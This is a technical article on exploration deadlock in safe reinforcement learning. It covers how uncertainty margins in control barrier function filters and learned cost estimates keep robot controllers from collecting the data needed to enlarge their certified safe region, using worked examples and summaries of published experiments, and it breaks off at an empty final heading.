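# Exploration deadlock in safe reinforcement learning: when uncertainty margins block the data that would shrink them

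## Barrier conditions, learned models and the uncertainty margin

Safe reinforcement learning is the study of agents that must learn by acting while staying out of dangerous states. An agent, such as the controller of a robot or a car, tries actions, observes the rewards and adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks an action in each state. To avoid dangerous states, it has to predict what its actions will do. If it must also learn the model behind those predictions, it needs a safety margin to cover the model's possible error. The margin is large where the agent has little data, so it can keep the agent out of the states whose data would shrink it. Learning then stalls in an exploration deadlock, where no permitted action yields data that would enlarge the region the agent may enter, even though a larger region is safe.

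### Why the training itself has to be safe

Much of the work in the field uses a weaker safety requirement. According to *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025), methods that limit expected cost typically ensure safety only for the final policy. That is often good enough in a simulator, where a robot that falls can simply be reset. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid robot's policy in simulation, correcting its unsafe actions as it learned, and then ran the policy on the physical robot without correction.

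When a physical machine falls, it can break or hurt somebody. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019) point out in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* that an agent without a model can find out what is unsafe only by interacting with its surroundings, so it may violate safety constraints before it has learned anything useful. Simulators rarely match the real world, so *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) aims to have agents learn on the real system, where the constraint has to hold from the first action.

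### The barrier condition and the safety filter

Most of this work describes the system by the equation

x' = f(x) + g(x)u

where x is the state, x' its rate of change and u the control input. The drift f gives the motion without any input, and g determines how the input enters. Control theorists call such a system control-affine, because x' depends on u linearly apart from the constant term f. Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions*, test their method on a small example: a car with speed v follows another at constant speed v₀, with a gap z between them. Then v' = (u − F(v))/m and z' = v₀ − v, where u is the wheel force, m the mass and F the rolling resistance.

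Safety enters through a function h of the state that is non-negative on the safe set and negative outside it. For the same kind of car Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, use h = z − 1.8v, which asks for a gap of at least 1.8 seconds of travel. The barrier condition limits how fast h may fall:

h'(x,u) ≥ −α(h(x))

Here h'(x,u) is the gradient of h multiplied by f(x) + g(x)u, and α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The function h is a control barrier function (CBF) if at every state some available input satisfies the condition.

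At the edge of the safe set h is zero, so the condition becomes h' ≥ 0, and the state can move along the edge but not cross it. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces this to a theorem Nagumo proved in the 1940s, which holds that, provided the gradient of h does not vanish on the edge, a set is invariant (a state that starts inside never leaves) if and only if h' ≥ 0 there. The condition is looser inside the set: with α(h) = ah, it guarantees h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−at), so h can shrink towards zero but never pass it. Earlier versions required h' ≥ 0 everywhere, so the state could never move closer to the edge. If a disturbance pushes the state slightly outside, −α(h) becomes positive and the condition forces h back up.

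Suppose v₀ = 14 and v = 20 metres per second, and α(h) = 0.5h. At a gap of 56 metres, h is 20, so h' must be at least −10. A car that holds its speed has h' = −6 and satisfies the condition. At 46 metres, h is 10 and h' must be at least −5, so the car has to brake at about 0.56 metres per second squared or more.

A safety filter enforces the condition at each step. The learning policy proposes an input, and the filter replaces it by the nearest one that passes:

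minimise ‖u − u_RL‖² over u, subject to h'(x,u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The constraint is linear in u, so this is a quadratic program that a computer can solve in real time. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the filter in this form, as a minimal change to the proposed action. Cheng and colleagues apply a discrete-time version to any reinforcement learning algorithm and require h at the next step to be at least (1 − η) times h now, for some η between 0 and 1. When no input satisfies this condition, they let the filter break it by an amount ε, at a very high penalty. The filter then guarantees only that the state stays in the somewhat larger set where h ≥ −ε/η.

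### A learned model with error bars

All of this presupposes f and g. When the agent does not know them, it has to estimate h' from data, and it needs to know how wrong the estimate could be. The standard tool is Gaussian process regression. The engineer chooses a kernel k, a function that sets how closely the unknown function's values at two points should agree. A point z here is a state together with an input. Given noisy measurements y at n points, the regression produces a mean μ and a standard deviation σ at any other point, by formulas that Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, write essentially as follows:

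μ(z) = cᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y

σ²(z) = k(z,z) − cᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹c

K holds the kernel values between all pairs of measured points, c holds those between z and each measured point, and s² is the variance of the measurement noise. The second formula subtracts the variance explained by the data from the prior variance. It does not contain y, so for a fixed kernel, σ depends on where the agent has measured but not on the values it found there.

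Suppose the prior variance is 1, the noise variance is 0.01 and the kernel is the squared exponential exp(−d²/2l²), where d is the distance between two points and l is the length scale. One measurement at distance l/2 from z reduces σ(z) from 1 to about 0.48. If the measurement is instead at distance 2l, σ(z) only falls to 0.99. Most of the difficulty with exploration arises because measurements reduce uncertainty very little except nearby.

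Methods differ in what they learn. Cheng and colleagues start from a rough nominal model and fit only an additive error that does not depend on the control input. Capone and colleagues fit every component of f(x) + g(x)u and can start from a prior mean of zero. Castañeda and colleagues fit only the error in h', a single number at each point, which is all the filter needs.

Whatever the choice, the output is a set of candidate models, consisting of all functions that differ from μ by at most βσ at every point and in every component, where the confidence factor β sets the width. The model is well calibrated, in the terminology of As and colleagues, if the true dynamics lie in this set at every stage of learning with probability at least 1 − δ. This single probability covers all points and all updates together. The set is then called a calibrated model set. Cheng and colleagues treat the confidence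 factor as a design parameter and give 2 as the value for 95% confidence, which is right for a Gaussian variable at one point. A trajectory passes through thousands of points, and a bound that holds at all of them generally needs a larger factor.

### The tightened condition

If the true dynamics lie in the calibrated set, the prediction for component i of x' is off by at most βσᵢ. The derivative h' weights each component by the matching partial derivative of h, so the predicted h' is off by at most β times the sum of |∂h/∂xᵢ|σᵢ. Subtracting this worst case from the prediction gives a condition the agent can check without knowing f and g:

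predicted h'(x,u) − β · c_h · σ(x,u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The subtracted term is the uncertainty margin, and c_h is a scale factor that converts error in the dynamics into error in h'. Any input that satisfies the condition with this margin also satisfies the true barrier condition, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The scale factor depends on what the model predicts. For Castañeda and colleagues it is 1, because they model the error in h' directly. Cheng and colleagues use the absolute values of the coefficients of a linear h. Capone and colleagues multiply the square root of the summed variances by the Lipschitz constant of h, which is the largest change in h per unit change in the state. Their method is simpler and slightly more cautious. If only the following car's acceleration is uncertain, the coefficient of v gives a factor of 1.8 and the Lipschitz constant gives 2.06, so the Lipschitz margin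 is 14% wider for the same data.

For the car at 46 metres, a βσ of 0.5 for its acceleration gives a margin of 0.9 with the smaller factor and raises the required braking from 0.56 to 1.06 metres per second squared. At 56 metres, holding speed was well within the safe limit, but the filter makes the car brake there too once βσ exceeds about 2.2. If the margin is larger than the brakes can offset, the filter rejects every input.

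σ also varies with u, and inputs unlike those in the data carry more uncertainty. The constraint is then no longer linear, and the filter has to solve a second-order cone program, which Castañeda and colleagues report is still fast enough for real-time use. Dhiman, Khojasteh and colleagues (2020), in *Control Barriers in Bayesian Learning of System Dynamics*, reach a program of the same type by another road. They treat the dynamics as a random draw from a Gaussian process and require the barrier condition to hold with a chosen probability.

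### What the confidence factor assumes

No finite set of measurements limits a function elsewhere unless one assumes something about how fast it can vary. The usual assumption is that the unknown function belongs to the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of the kernel, roughly the space of functions one can build from it, and that its norm there is at most a known number B. The norm measures roughness: the difference between the function's values at two points is at most the norm times a distance that the kernel defines between them. Under this assumption Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, prove that after t − 1 measurements the factor

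β = B + R√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

is large enough. R bounds the size of the noise, in the sense that its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation R, and γ is the information gain, explained below. Capone and colleagues use this form.

The formula matters a good deal in practice. Castañeda and colleagues state their guarantee with an older bound, derived from the work of Srinivas and colleagues, in which β is the square root of 2B² + 300γ ln³(t/δ). With B = 1, R = 1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 10, the older bound gives about 1,150 after 100 measurements and the newer one about 6.3. Hardly any controller could work with a margin of 1,150 standard deviations. (Notation varies as well: Srinivas and colleagues and Prajapat and colleagues write √β where others write β.)

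A weaker point is B, the upper bound on the norm. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) argues that engineers cannot currently derive such a bound from what they typically know, and cites experiments in which an invalid bound led to significant safety violations. Guessing high does not solve the problem, because a bound that is too large makes the agent overly conservative, as *PACSBO* (2024) observes. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) proposes removing the norm from the safety argument and relying on a Lipschitz constant of the unknown function and a bound on the noise. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that a Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate as the norm, and instead over-estimates the norm from data. In most of this literature, then, the guarantee "with probability at least 1 − δ"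 is conditional on a guessed or estimated number.

Some work assumes Lipschitz continuity alongside the norm bound. As and colleagues assume that the dynamics are Lipschitz continuous so that they can infer the safety of a new policy from that of a similar one.

Dhiman and colleagues take a Bayesian view, which requires the right prior instead of the norm bound B. This isn't a special case of the norm assumption, because a function drawn from a Gaussian process with, for example, a squared exponential kernel has infinite norm almost surely, as Srinivas and colleagues note.

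### What data can remove, and how quickly

The standard deviation σ measures uncertainty about the dynamics, which shrinks as the agent collects data. With prior variance 1, n measurements at one point leave a variance of s²/(n + s²), which goes to zero as n grows. More data does not remove random disturbances. A gust of wind moves a drone however well the agent knows the drone's dynamics, so a filter that guarantees safety must also leave room for the gust. The part of the margin that no amount of data can remove is the noise floor. In the analysis of Prajapat and colleagues, it appears as a lower limit on the accuracy they can guarantee, proportional to the largest disturbance. Without noise, they can make the tolerance as small as they like.

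The time it takes to eliminate the removable part depends on the information gain, which is the mutual information between a set of measurements and the unknown function, ½ log det(I + K/s²). Its maximum over all sets of T points is γ, which *Improved Regret Analysis in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2025) describes as the complexity parameter of the kernel. Srinivas and colleagues show that in d dimensions γ grows at most like d log T for linear functions, (log T)^(d+1) for the squared exponential kernel, and a power of T below 1 times a logarithm for the rougher Matérn kernels.

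They also show that the information in a sequence of measurements equals the sum of ½ log(1 + σ²/s²), where each σ is the uncertainty at the measured point just before the measurement. If an agent always measured where σ was above some threshold, every measurement would add at least a fixed amount, and the sum would grow in proportion to T. But the sum cannot exceed γ, which grows more slowly, so after a finite time σ no longer exceeds the threshold at any point the agent can choose. Proofs that safe exploration ends in finite time commonly rest on this argument, but it covers only the points the agent may visit, and σ can stay high permanently elsewhere.

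In those places the margin can even widen. β includes γ, so it rises a little with every measurement, even one far from the point in question. Prajapat and colleagues prevent this by keeping only models consistent with the current bounds and all earlier ones, so their calibrated set never grows.

### Where the agent starts and where it can retreat

An agent starts from a safe seed, the set of states or policies that the designer knows to be safe before learning begins. This can come from a simulator or from recorded demonstrations, as suggested by As and colleagues. The agent then works within its certified region, the states in which it can show that it stays safe under every model in the calibrated set. If the learning policy no longer passes the safety check, a fallback policy takes over, which is known to keep the agent safe when it starts from certain states. Most earlier methods assume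 that such a policy exists, according to Capone and colleagues. Returnability is the guarantee that the agent can get back to a known safe set from wherever it is going. Prajapat and colleagues ensure this by requiring every plan to end in the safe set under all the models not yet ruled out, although the agent usually replans on the way and need not actually go back.

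## How the margin stops learning

An exploration deadlock builds up early in learning, in a loop:

1. The agent has data only from around its safe seed, so σ is large everywhere else.
2. A large σ means a large uncertainty margin, and few inputs or none satisfy the tightened condition.
3. The filter therefore keeps the agent close to the seed.
4. The agent goes on measuring, but only in states it already knows fairly well.
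5. σ falls a little further there and stays the same outside, which leads back to step 2.

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017) describes both parts of this loop. The agent may try only state-action pairs that keep it inside the region of attraction, the set of states from which its current policy brings it back to a target. To enlarge that region, it has to reduce its uncertainty at those same pairs.

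Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, formalize this further for systems without random disturbances. Their uncertain model assigns a set of possible next states to every state and action. A set of state-action pairs is a feasible zone if all its states satisfy the constraint and every possible next state is also in the zone. A less uncertain model has smaller sets of next states, so more pairs qualify for the zone. Their method alternates between finding the largest zone under the current model and finding the least uncertain model that data from this zone allow. It reaches what they call an equilibrium when neither the zone nor the model changes any more. If a larger zone is truly safe, the agent is then in an exploration deadlock.

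An agent can miss the data it needs because the filter forbids the states where the data are, because the reward gives it no reason to visit those states even when the filter permits them, or because it visits them but applies inputs that reveal little. The margin directly causes the first problem, as in the following example.

### A wall and a margin of 1.5

Take an agent on a line whose position x changes at the rate

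x' = u + d(x), with |u| ≤ 1

It has to stay left of a wall at x = 1, so h = 1 − x, and let α(h) = h. The drift d is unknown to the agent. It is in fact zero everywhere, and the model also predicts zero, but before the agent has taken any measurements the prediction could be off by 1.5 in either direction. Since h' = −u − d, the tightened condition is −u − 1.5 ≥ −(1 − x), or

u ≤ 1 − x − 1.5

At x = −0.5 the right-hand side is zero, so the agent may stay still but not advance. Between −0.5 and 0.5 only negative inputs are certified, so the filter drives the agent back. At x = 0.5 the only certified input is full reverse, u = −1, and beyond 0.5 no input is certified. If d were known, the condition would be u ≤ 1 − x, and the agent could stay still anywhere up to the wall.

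Suppose the agent starts at x = −2 and heads for the wall as fast as the filter allows. It moves at full speed to −1.5, slows down from there, and after about 3.5 seconds is at −0.55. It gets as close to −0.5 as it likes but never past it. On the way it can measure d by subtracting u from its observed speed. It finds zero each time, so the margin vanishes in the states it has passed. But if a measurement carries no information about neighbouring states, the margin just to the right of −0.5 is still 1.5 in the next episode, and it will still be 1.5 after a million more measurements on the left. The gap between the agent and the wall stays at 1.5. (A Gaussian process with a very short length scale behaves almost like this.)

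With the same filter and prior margin, the outcome depends on the seed. If the agent starts at x = 0.4, the filter sends it back at a speed of at least 0.9, and the agent measures d along the whole path from x = 0.4 to x = −0.5. It can then return to 0.4, and the gap is 0.6.

Capone and colleagues call a filter invalid where it rejects every input, as this one does to the right of 0.5. There is also a problem to the left of 0.5, because the margin exceeds the strongest input. If d really were 1.5, the agent would drift right at 0.5 per second even in full reverse, until the filter rejected every input. The tightened condition therefore guarantees safety only while some input satisfies it. With d = 0 and a start at −2, the agent never reaches a state where no input does.

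### What extrapolation changes

The agent gets further if its data also limit the possible values of d in unvisited states, and Yang, Zheng and Li prove that some such link is necessary for growth. The usual assumption is that d is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that it changes by at most L per unit of distance. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) uses this assumption to infer how a system behaves near its data points without fitting a model. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) applies it to the safety value of a state. The agent may enter a new state if a neighbour's lower confidence bound, minus L times the distance between the two states, reaches the safety threshold.

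In the example, suppose that the agent has measured d up to some point, that the gap from there to the wall is g, and that the agent refits its model after each episode. At a distance r beyond the last measurement the margin is now Lr instead of 1.5. The agent can advance until the remaining room, g − r, equals the margin. That gives r = g/(1 + L), and the new gap is

g − g/(1 + L) = g · L/(1 + L)

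With L = 4, each episode multiplies the gap by 0.8, so it shrinks from 1.5 to 1.2, then to 0.96. An agent with a goal at x = 0.8 needs a gap of 0.2 or less. The ninth episode after the first refit brings the gap to 0.201, and the tenth brings it below 0.2.

The number of episodes grows roughly in proportion to L. Reaching the same goal takes 3 episodes with L = 1 and 42 with L = 20. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* requires only a valid Lipschitz constant, which need not be tight. That is enough for safety, but an engineer who doubles L as a precaution also roughly doubles the learning time.

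If gusts or sensor noise set a floor of 0.2 on the margin, the margin at distance r is 0.2 + Lr. Each episode then multiplies the amount by which the gap exceeds 0.2 by 0.8, so the gap approaches 0.2 without going below it.

To compare the cases, we define the reward for an episode as minus the distance between the agent's final position and the goal at 0.8, ignoring travel time. The table covers the ten episodes after the first refit.

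| Case | Smallest permitted gap in the tenth episode | Total reward over ten episodes | Reward per episode in the long run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent knows d | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No extrapolation | 1.5 | −13 | −1.3 |
| Extrapolation, L = 4 | 0.16 | −3.39 | 0 |
| Extrapolation, L = 4, noise floor 0.2 | 0.34 | −4.64 | approaches 0 |

The noise floor appears to cause little loss here because the goal happens to lie exactly at the limit the agent approaches. With a goal at 0.9, the agent would lose 0.1 in every episode however long it learned. The loss also depends on the form of the reward. If the reward is 1 for arriving at 0.8 and 0 otherwise, the agent with the noise floor never receives any reward, because it approaches the goal without reaching it.

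Much of the delay in the example occurs because the agent refits only between episodes. An agent that refitted continuously, with noiseless measurements, would always have zero margin at its own position and could approach the wall in the first episode.

### Data the agent could collect but does not

The agent in the example collects useful data only because its goal lies in the direction where data are missing. Suppose there is also a small reward at x = −2, and the agent has not yet discovered the one at 0.8. An agent that maximises predicted reward will stay at −2. The filter would let it go as far as −0.5, and with extrapolation, data from there would make the region start to grow, but the agent's objective gives it no reason to go. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) points out that measurements can expand the safe set even where the model predicts little reward, and adds a bonus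 proportional to σ to the reward.

Data can also be uninformative because of the inputs. Control theorists have known a version of this since the 1960s as the turn-off phenomenon, which *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes for a linear system with a single state. Say the next state is x + bu, the controller wants it close to zero, and it knows b only as a quantity with mean 1 and standard deviation s. The expected square of the next state is (x + u)² + s²u², and the input that minimises it is

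u = −x/(1 + s²)

A controller that is certain about b applies the input −x, but one with uncertainty s = 3 applies only a tenth of that. The controller learns about b only by applying an input u and observing the result, and the information in a noisy measurement is proportional to u². At s = 3 each step therefore yields a hundredth of the information, so s stays large and the inputs stay small. This caution comes from the objective itself, not from a filter that forbids inputs, and it can prevent learning entirely.

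A system with a safety filter may apply large inputs and still not collect the data the filter needs. For example, a car that has only accelerated has no data on its brakes. *Recursively Feasible Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions* (2022) warns that an agent that has applied only the inputs its task requires may find no certified input once it nears the edge of the safe set. Neither a better rule for extrapolating between states nor a larger certified region would help such an agent.

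### Experiments with barrier filters

In *Control Barrier Functions With Real-Time Gaussian Process Modeling*, Gutierrez and Hoagg (2025) measure most directly how much the margin hinders the controller. They simulate a pendulum and a wheeled robot with partly unknown dynamics. Every millisecond, their Gaussian process adds a new measurement and discards an old one, keeping 100 data points. They run each system once with a filter that uses the current prediction and margin, and once with a filter that keeps the initial ones. The controller that pursues the task uses the current model in both runs.

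The pendulum has to stay within 45 degrees of upright and follow a target that swings to 99% of that limit. It follows the target throughout with the updated filter, but with the frozen filter it does so only until it nears the limit, where the filter repeatedly intervenes. The initial margin on the angular acceleration is about 1,005 radians per second squared, about thirty times what the task controller may command. The filter can still find an input because Gutierrez and Hoagg put no bound on the inputs it may apply.

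Freezing the filter harms the robot's performance more. The robot has to visit a series of goals in a walled area of 5 by 4 metres with four round obstacles. It reaches them with the updated filter, but with the frozen one the filter is active the whole time and the robot misses its goals, although it never violates a constraint. This is good evidence that a margin that does not shrink can ruin performance while keeping the system safe. It does not show the whole loop, because the model kept learning in the frozen runs and only the filter was not updated with what the model had learned.

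Cheng, Zhao and Hovakimyan (2022) argue in *Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning Using Disturbance-Observer-Based Control Barrier Functions* that filters based on learned models are too conservative to allow efficient exploration until they have a lot of data. They instead use a disturbance observer, which needs no training data because it estimates the current model error from the difference between predicted and observed motion. They compare it with the Gaussian process filter that Cheng, Orosz and colleagues introduced in 2019. On a simulated unicycle, the agent with the observer consistently learned a good policy within 60 episodes, while the agent with the Gaussian process needed at least 90. On a simulated quadrotor, the agent with the observer took fewer than 2,000 episodes, while in most trials the agent with the Gaussian process had not found an equally good policy after 6,000.

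These numbers fit the argument, but they are weak evidence for it because the Gaussian process filter was not especially cautious in these runs. Its violation rate was 12% in the first 50 unicycle episodes, compared with zero for the observer, and 91.4% in the first 500 quadrotor episodes, compared with 15.8%. Cheng, Zhao and Hovakimyan attribute the violations to the 2019 method's fixed confidence factor, which can make the margin too small, especially when data are scarce. An agent with too small a margin may also learn slowly, either because its model is bad or because it keeps failing, and the comparison cannot distinguish these causes from excess caution.

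### Agents that stall on their own cost estimates

The clearest cases of agents that stop exploring come from constrained reinforcement learning without a filter. There the agent learns from experience to estimate the future cost of its actions, and maximises reward while keeping that estimate under a limit.

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) uses a small grid world called GuardedMaze, with two routes to a goal. On the short route, the agent crosses a block where there may be a guard it cannot see in advance. Crossing costs 2 without the guard and 20 with it. The long route always costs 4. The limit is 5, and for the risk-averse agents it applies to the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes. The short route costs 4.7 on average if the guard is there in 15% of episodes, and 3.8 if it is there in 10%. Both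 averages are under the limit, but the worst 5% of episodes cost 20, so a risk-averse agent should take the long route.

The agent loses 1 point for each of the first 32 steps and gains 16 for reaching the goal. If it takes neither route, it loses 32 points and incurs no cost. McCarthy and colleagues also placed a bonus of 1 point in a corner of the maze to encourage agents to explore the long route, because agents had got stuck there in early experiments. They trained each algorithm ten times for 500,000 steps and counted a failed run as 500,000 steps in the averages.

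| Agent | Guard in 15% of episodes: runs that settled on the long route | Average steps | Guard in 10% of episodes: runs that settled on the long route | Average steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk-neutral | 0 of 10 | – | 0 of 10 | – |
| Risk-averse (WCSAC) | 6 of 10 | 308,000 | 3 of 10 | 425,000 |
| Risk-averse with optimistic exploration (ORAC) | 10 of 10 | 230,000 | 8 of 10 | 263,000 |

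The risk-neutral agent took the short route every time. WCSAC, an established risk-averse algorithm, could get stuck taking neither route. McCarthy and colleagues think WCSAC overestimates the cost of the long route and therefore explores too little to correct the estimate. They did not test this explanation separately, but the remedy they based on it worked.

The remedy, ORAC, adds a second policy that the agent uses only to collect data. Several networks estimate reward and cost from the same experience, and their disagreement serves as a measure of uncertainty. The exploring policy shifts each action towards higher values of

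(reward estimate + β_R × disagreement) − weight × (cost estimate − β_C × disagreement)

so it gives poorly known actions the benefit of the doubt on both counts. The weight on cost falls when the optimistic cost estimate is below the limit. The permitted shift shrinks to zero over the course of training. With ten runs per setting, neither difference from WCSAC is conclusive on its own (Fisher's exact test gives p-values of about 0.09 and 0.07), but they point the same way, and for the two settings together the p-value is below 0.01.

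It is harder to tell how much the optimism reduces safety. McCarthy and colleagues state that ORAC does not guarantee safe exploration and aims only for a safe policy at the end, and they don't report how many violations occurred during training in the maze. Some of their other tests provide a hint. In PointButton1, a simulated robot has to press the right button among moving obstacles, with a limit of 10 on the average cost over the worst half of episodes. ORAC's average was 9.6 and WCSAC's was 11.9. But when McCarthy and colleagues varied the two optimism factors, all four alternative settings exceeded the limit, with costs between 10.3 and 14.3. Under a stricter criterion, which averages over the worst quarter of episodes, both algorithms exceeded the limit. ORAC had a slightly higher cost than WCSAC (12.7 against 11.4) and a somewhat higher reward. So the benefit depends on careful tuning,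 which an engineer would have to do on a system where violations are acceptable.

In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom to turn a pen to a given orientation, under increasingly strict safety limits. Dropping the pen incurs a cost of 1 and can happen only once per episode, so a cost limit of 0.1 allows a drop in roughly one episode out of ten. They used Constrained Policy Optimization, a standard algorithm that tries to satisfy the limit at every update. As they lowered the limit, the hand dropped the pen less often but got worse at the task. At 0.01 it learned nothing about the task and settled on staying still. A motionless hand rarely drops the pen, so this policy does very well if judged only by the cost limit. They used a limit of 0.1 for their main experiments on this task because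 the algorithms failed to learn it with a limit of zero.

Mani and colleagues blame early experience. The agent fails often at the start, learns to expect failure everywhere, and then stops visiting the states that would correct this expectation. They illustrate this with a simpler test, in which an agent on a grid-world island has to reach a goal without stepping into the water. The agent explores at first, then ends up moving back and forth between two or three cells near its start, and its value estimates are low for all states, dangerous or not. When they gave it the distance to the nearest water as an extra input, it distinguished dangerous states from safe ones and learned to reach the goal. They also tried resetting the agent during training to make it forget its early failures, but this led to many more failures and hardly improved its performance.

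Both studies show the same feedback between caution and missing data as the barrier case, although neither involves a barrier margin. A stricter requirement also has a similar effect in the barrier case. In the one-dimensional example, the agent stops at x = 1 minus the margin, so doubling the prior margin from 1.5 to 3 moves its stopping point from −0.5 to −2. An agent that starts at −2 then cannot advance.

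The pessimism has a different source, however. A few early accidents can make a learned cost estimate too high, but they cannot inflate σ when the kernel is fixed. Optimistic exploration can correct an overestimated cost, but a well-calibrated margin is not a mistake in this sense, because the agent's data don't rule out that one of the dangerous models in the set is the true one. If the agent used the optimistic end of the range in its safety condition, as ORAC does with its cost estimate, it would escape the deadlock by giving up the guarantee.

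## When the certified region can grow at all

An agent that keeps its safety guarantee has to enlarge its certified region using only data from inside that region. Yang and colleagues prove when the region can grow this way. They describe the end of exploration as an equilibrium between zone and model. They consider a deterministic discrete-time system, where the action u in state x leads to the next state f(x,u). The agent knows which states violate the constraint but does not know f.

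### The condition for growth

As before, the uncertain model F assigns each state-action pair (x,u) a set F(x,u) of possible next states. Yang and colleagues assume that this set always contains the true next state f(x,u), whereas a calibrated model set contains the true dynamics only with a stated probability. In a feasible zone Z, all states satisfy the constraint and all possible next states are also states of Z, so the agent always has another permitted action. Any union of feasible zones is feasible, so the union of all of them is the maximum feasible zone. Its states form the certified region.

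Yang and colleagues call a zone Z expandable if the maximum feasible zone under the same model is larger. They prove that Z is expandable exactly when some non-empty set D of state-action pairs outside Z has states that all satisfy the constraint, and every possible next state of a pair in D belongs to Z or D. If such a D exists, Z and D together form a larger feasible zone. Conversely, if the maximum zone is larger than Z, the pairs that Z lacks can serve as D. The new pairs may depend on one another. For instance, two states may be safe only because each has an action that leads to the other.

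The agent can find the maximum zone for its current model by computation alone, but it needs a better model to expand the zone further. Suppose that Z is the maximum zone under the old model and that a larger zone is feasible under the new one. By a corollary of the theorem, the new model must then exclude a next state that the old model allowed for at least one pair outside Z. Otherwise, the added pairs would have met the conditions under the old model too, and Z would not have been the maximum. Learning more only about pairs inside Z is therefore not enough.

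The agent can measure only inside Z, so the certified region can grow only if those measurements also restrict what can happen outside. Yang and colleagues conclude that the dynamics must have some kind of continuity, and they assume that f is Lipschitz continuous with constant L. But their corollary requires only some link between inside and outside, such as an unknown mass that affects the motion everywhere.

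*Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* (Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2023) assumes a much stronger link, in which the next state is Ax, where x is the current state and A is an unknown matrix from a known range. In one example, the state has two components, which must both stay between 1 and 3. The diagonal entries of A lie between 1 and 2, and the others between 0 and 1. At first, (1,1) is the only starting state from which the next state is safe under every possible A. The agent starts there and observes (1,2). The first row of A must then be (1,0) and the second (a, 2 − a), with a between 0 and 1. This makes (2,1) a safe start as well, because the second component of the next state is 2a + (2 − a) = a + 2, which is at most 3. The agent starts there, observes (2,3) and concludes that a = 1. It could not have determined A by starting only from (1,1).

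For such linear systems, Ahmadi and colleagues can also detect a deadlock exactly. With n state components, their algorithm needs at most n measurements, each at a state that is not a linear combination of those already measured. If every safe starting state is a linear combination of the measured states, further safe measurements add no information. If more than one matrix still fits the data at that point, no sequence of safe measurements can identify A.

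### Ruling out transitions

Yang and colleagues call their alternating method safe equilibrium exploration (SEE). To find the maximum feasible zone under the current model, SEE computes how soon the agent could violate the constraint if every transition were the worst one in F and the agent chose its later actions as well as possible. If this takes n steps, the pair gets the value G = γⁿ, with γ between 0 and 1. If it never happens, G is 0. So G is 1 where x itself violates the constraint, and elsewhere

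G(x,u) = γ · max over x' in F(x,u) of [min over u' of G(x',u')]

Each application of this equation multiplies the error in G by at most γ, so applying it repeatedly converges to the right values from any starting guess. The pairs with G = 0 form the maximum feasible zone.

The agent then tries each state-action pair in this zone once. Because the system is deterministic and Yang and colleagues assume exact measurements, the agent sees the pair's true next state and can delete all others from the model. For a pair outside the zone, it deletes a next state x' if no function with Lipschitz constant L can pass through x' and also stay within F everywhere else. For example, if L is 2 and a measured pair leads to the state y, then for an unvisited pair at distance 1 from the measured pair, the agent can delete every next state more than 2 away from y. These deletions may in turn exclude next states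 of pairs further out.

The second kind of deletion is hard to carry out completely. Yang and colleagues represent the model as a graph with one node for each combination of a pair and a possible next state. They join two nodes for different pairs if the nodes are compatible with the Lipschitz bound. With N pairs, a complete candidate for the dynamics is a clique of size N, which is a set of N nodes, one per pair, that are all joined to each other. The agent can delete a next state exactly when its node belongs to no such clique. Deciding whether a graph contains a clique of a given size is NP-complete, and nobody knows a fast general algorithm for it. Yang and colleagues therefore treat the exact update as NP-hard, although they do not show that the graphs that arise from Lipschitz bounds are among the hard cases.

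They therefore use a simpler test. The agent deletes x' if some other pair has no remaining next state compatible with x', and it repeats this until it can delete nothing more. The test never deletes a true transition if L is large enough, because the true transitions are all compatible with each other. But it can keep next states that should be deleted, because x' may be compatible with every other pair separately even though no single function fits all of them. In the worst case, the running time grows with N³M³, where M is the size of the largest set of next states. Their largest test problem has 35,805 pairs, which is small for a robot.

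### Where exploration ends

Each update only removes possible next states from the model, so a zone that was feasible before the update remains feasible after it, and the next maximum zone contains it. When the zone and the model both stop changing, they are at equilibrium, and each is the best that the other allows. For the proof, Yang and colleagues show that removing next states in stages gives the same model as starting from the prior model and using all the data from the final zone at once.

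With finitely many states and actions, SEE must reach an equilibrium after finitely many iterations, because every iteration before that rules out at least one next state or enlarges the zone. In a continuous space, the improvements can go on forever, as in the one-dimensional example, where the gap to the wall keeps shrinking.

An agent can reach an equilibrium before it has found everything that is safe, because the same system and prior model can have several equilibria. The largest zone that is truly safe always belongs to one, since an agent with data from all of it would know the dynamics there and could certify exactly that zone. But the lemmas of Yang and colleagues imply that SEE with the exact model update ends at the smallest equilibrium, because every equilibrium zone contains the first zone that the agent computes from its prior model and, by the same argument, every later one.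 The agent is therefore in an exploration deadlock when the smallest equilibrium is smaller than the largest. Nothing it does inside the zone can then restart the process, but outside information can, such as recorded data from beyond the zone.

### How far the algorithm got

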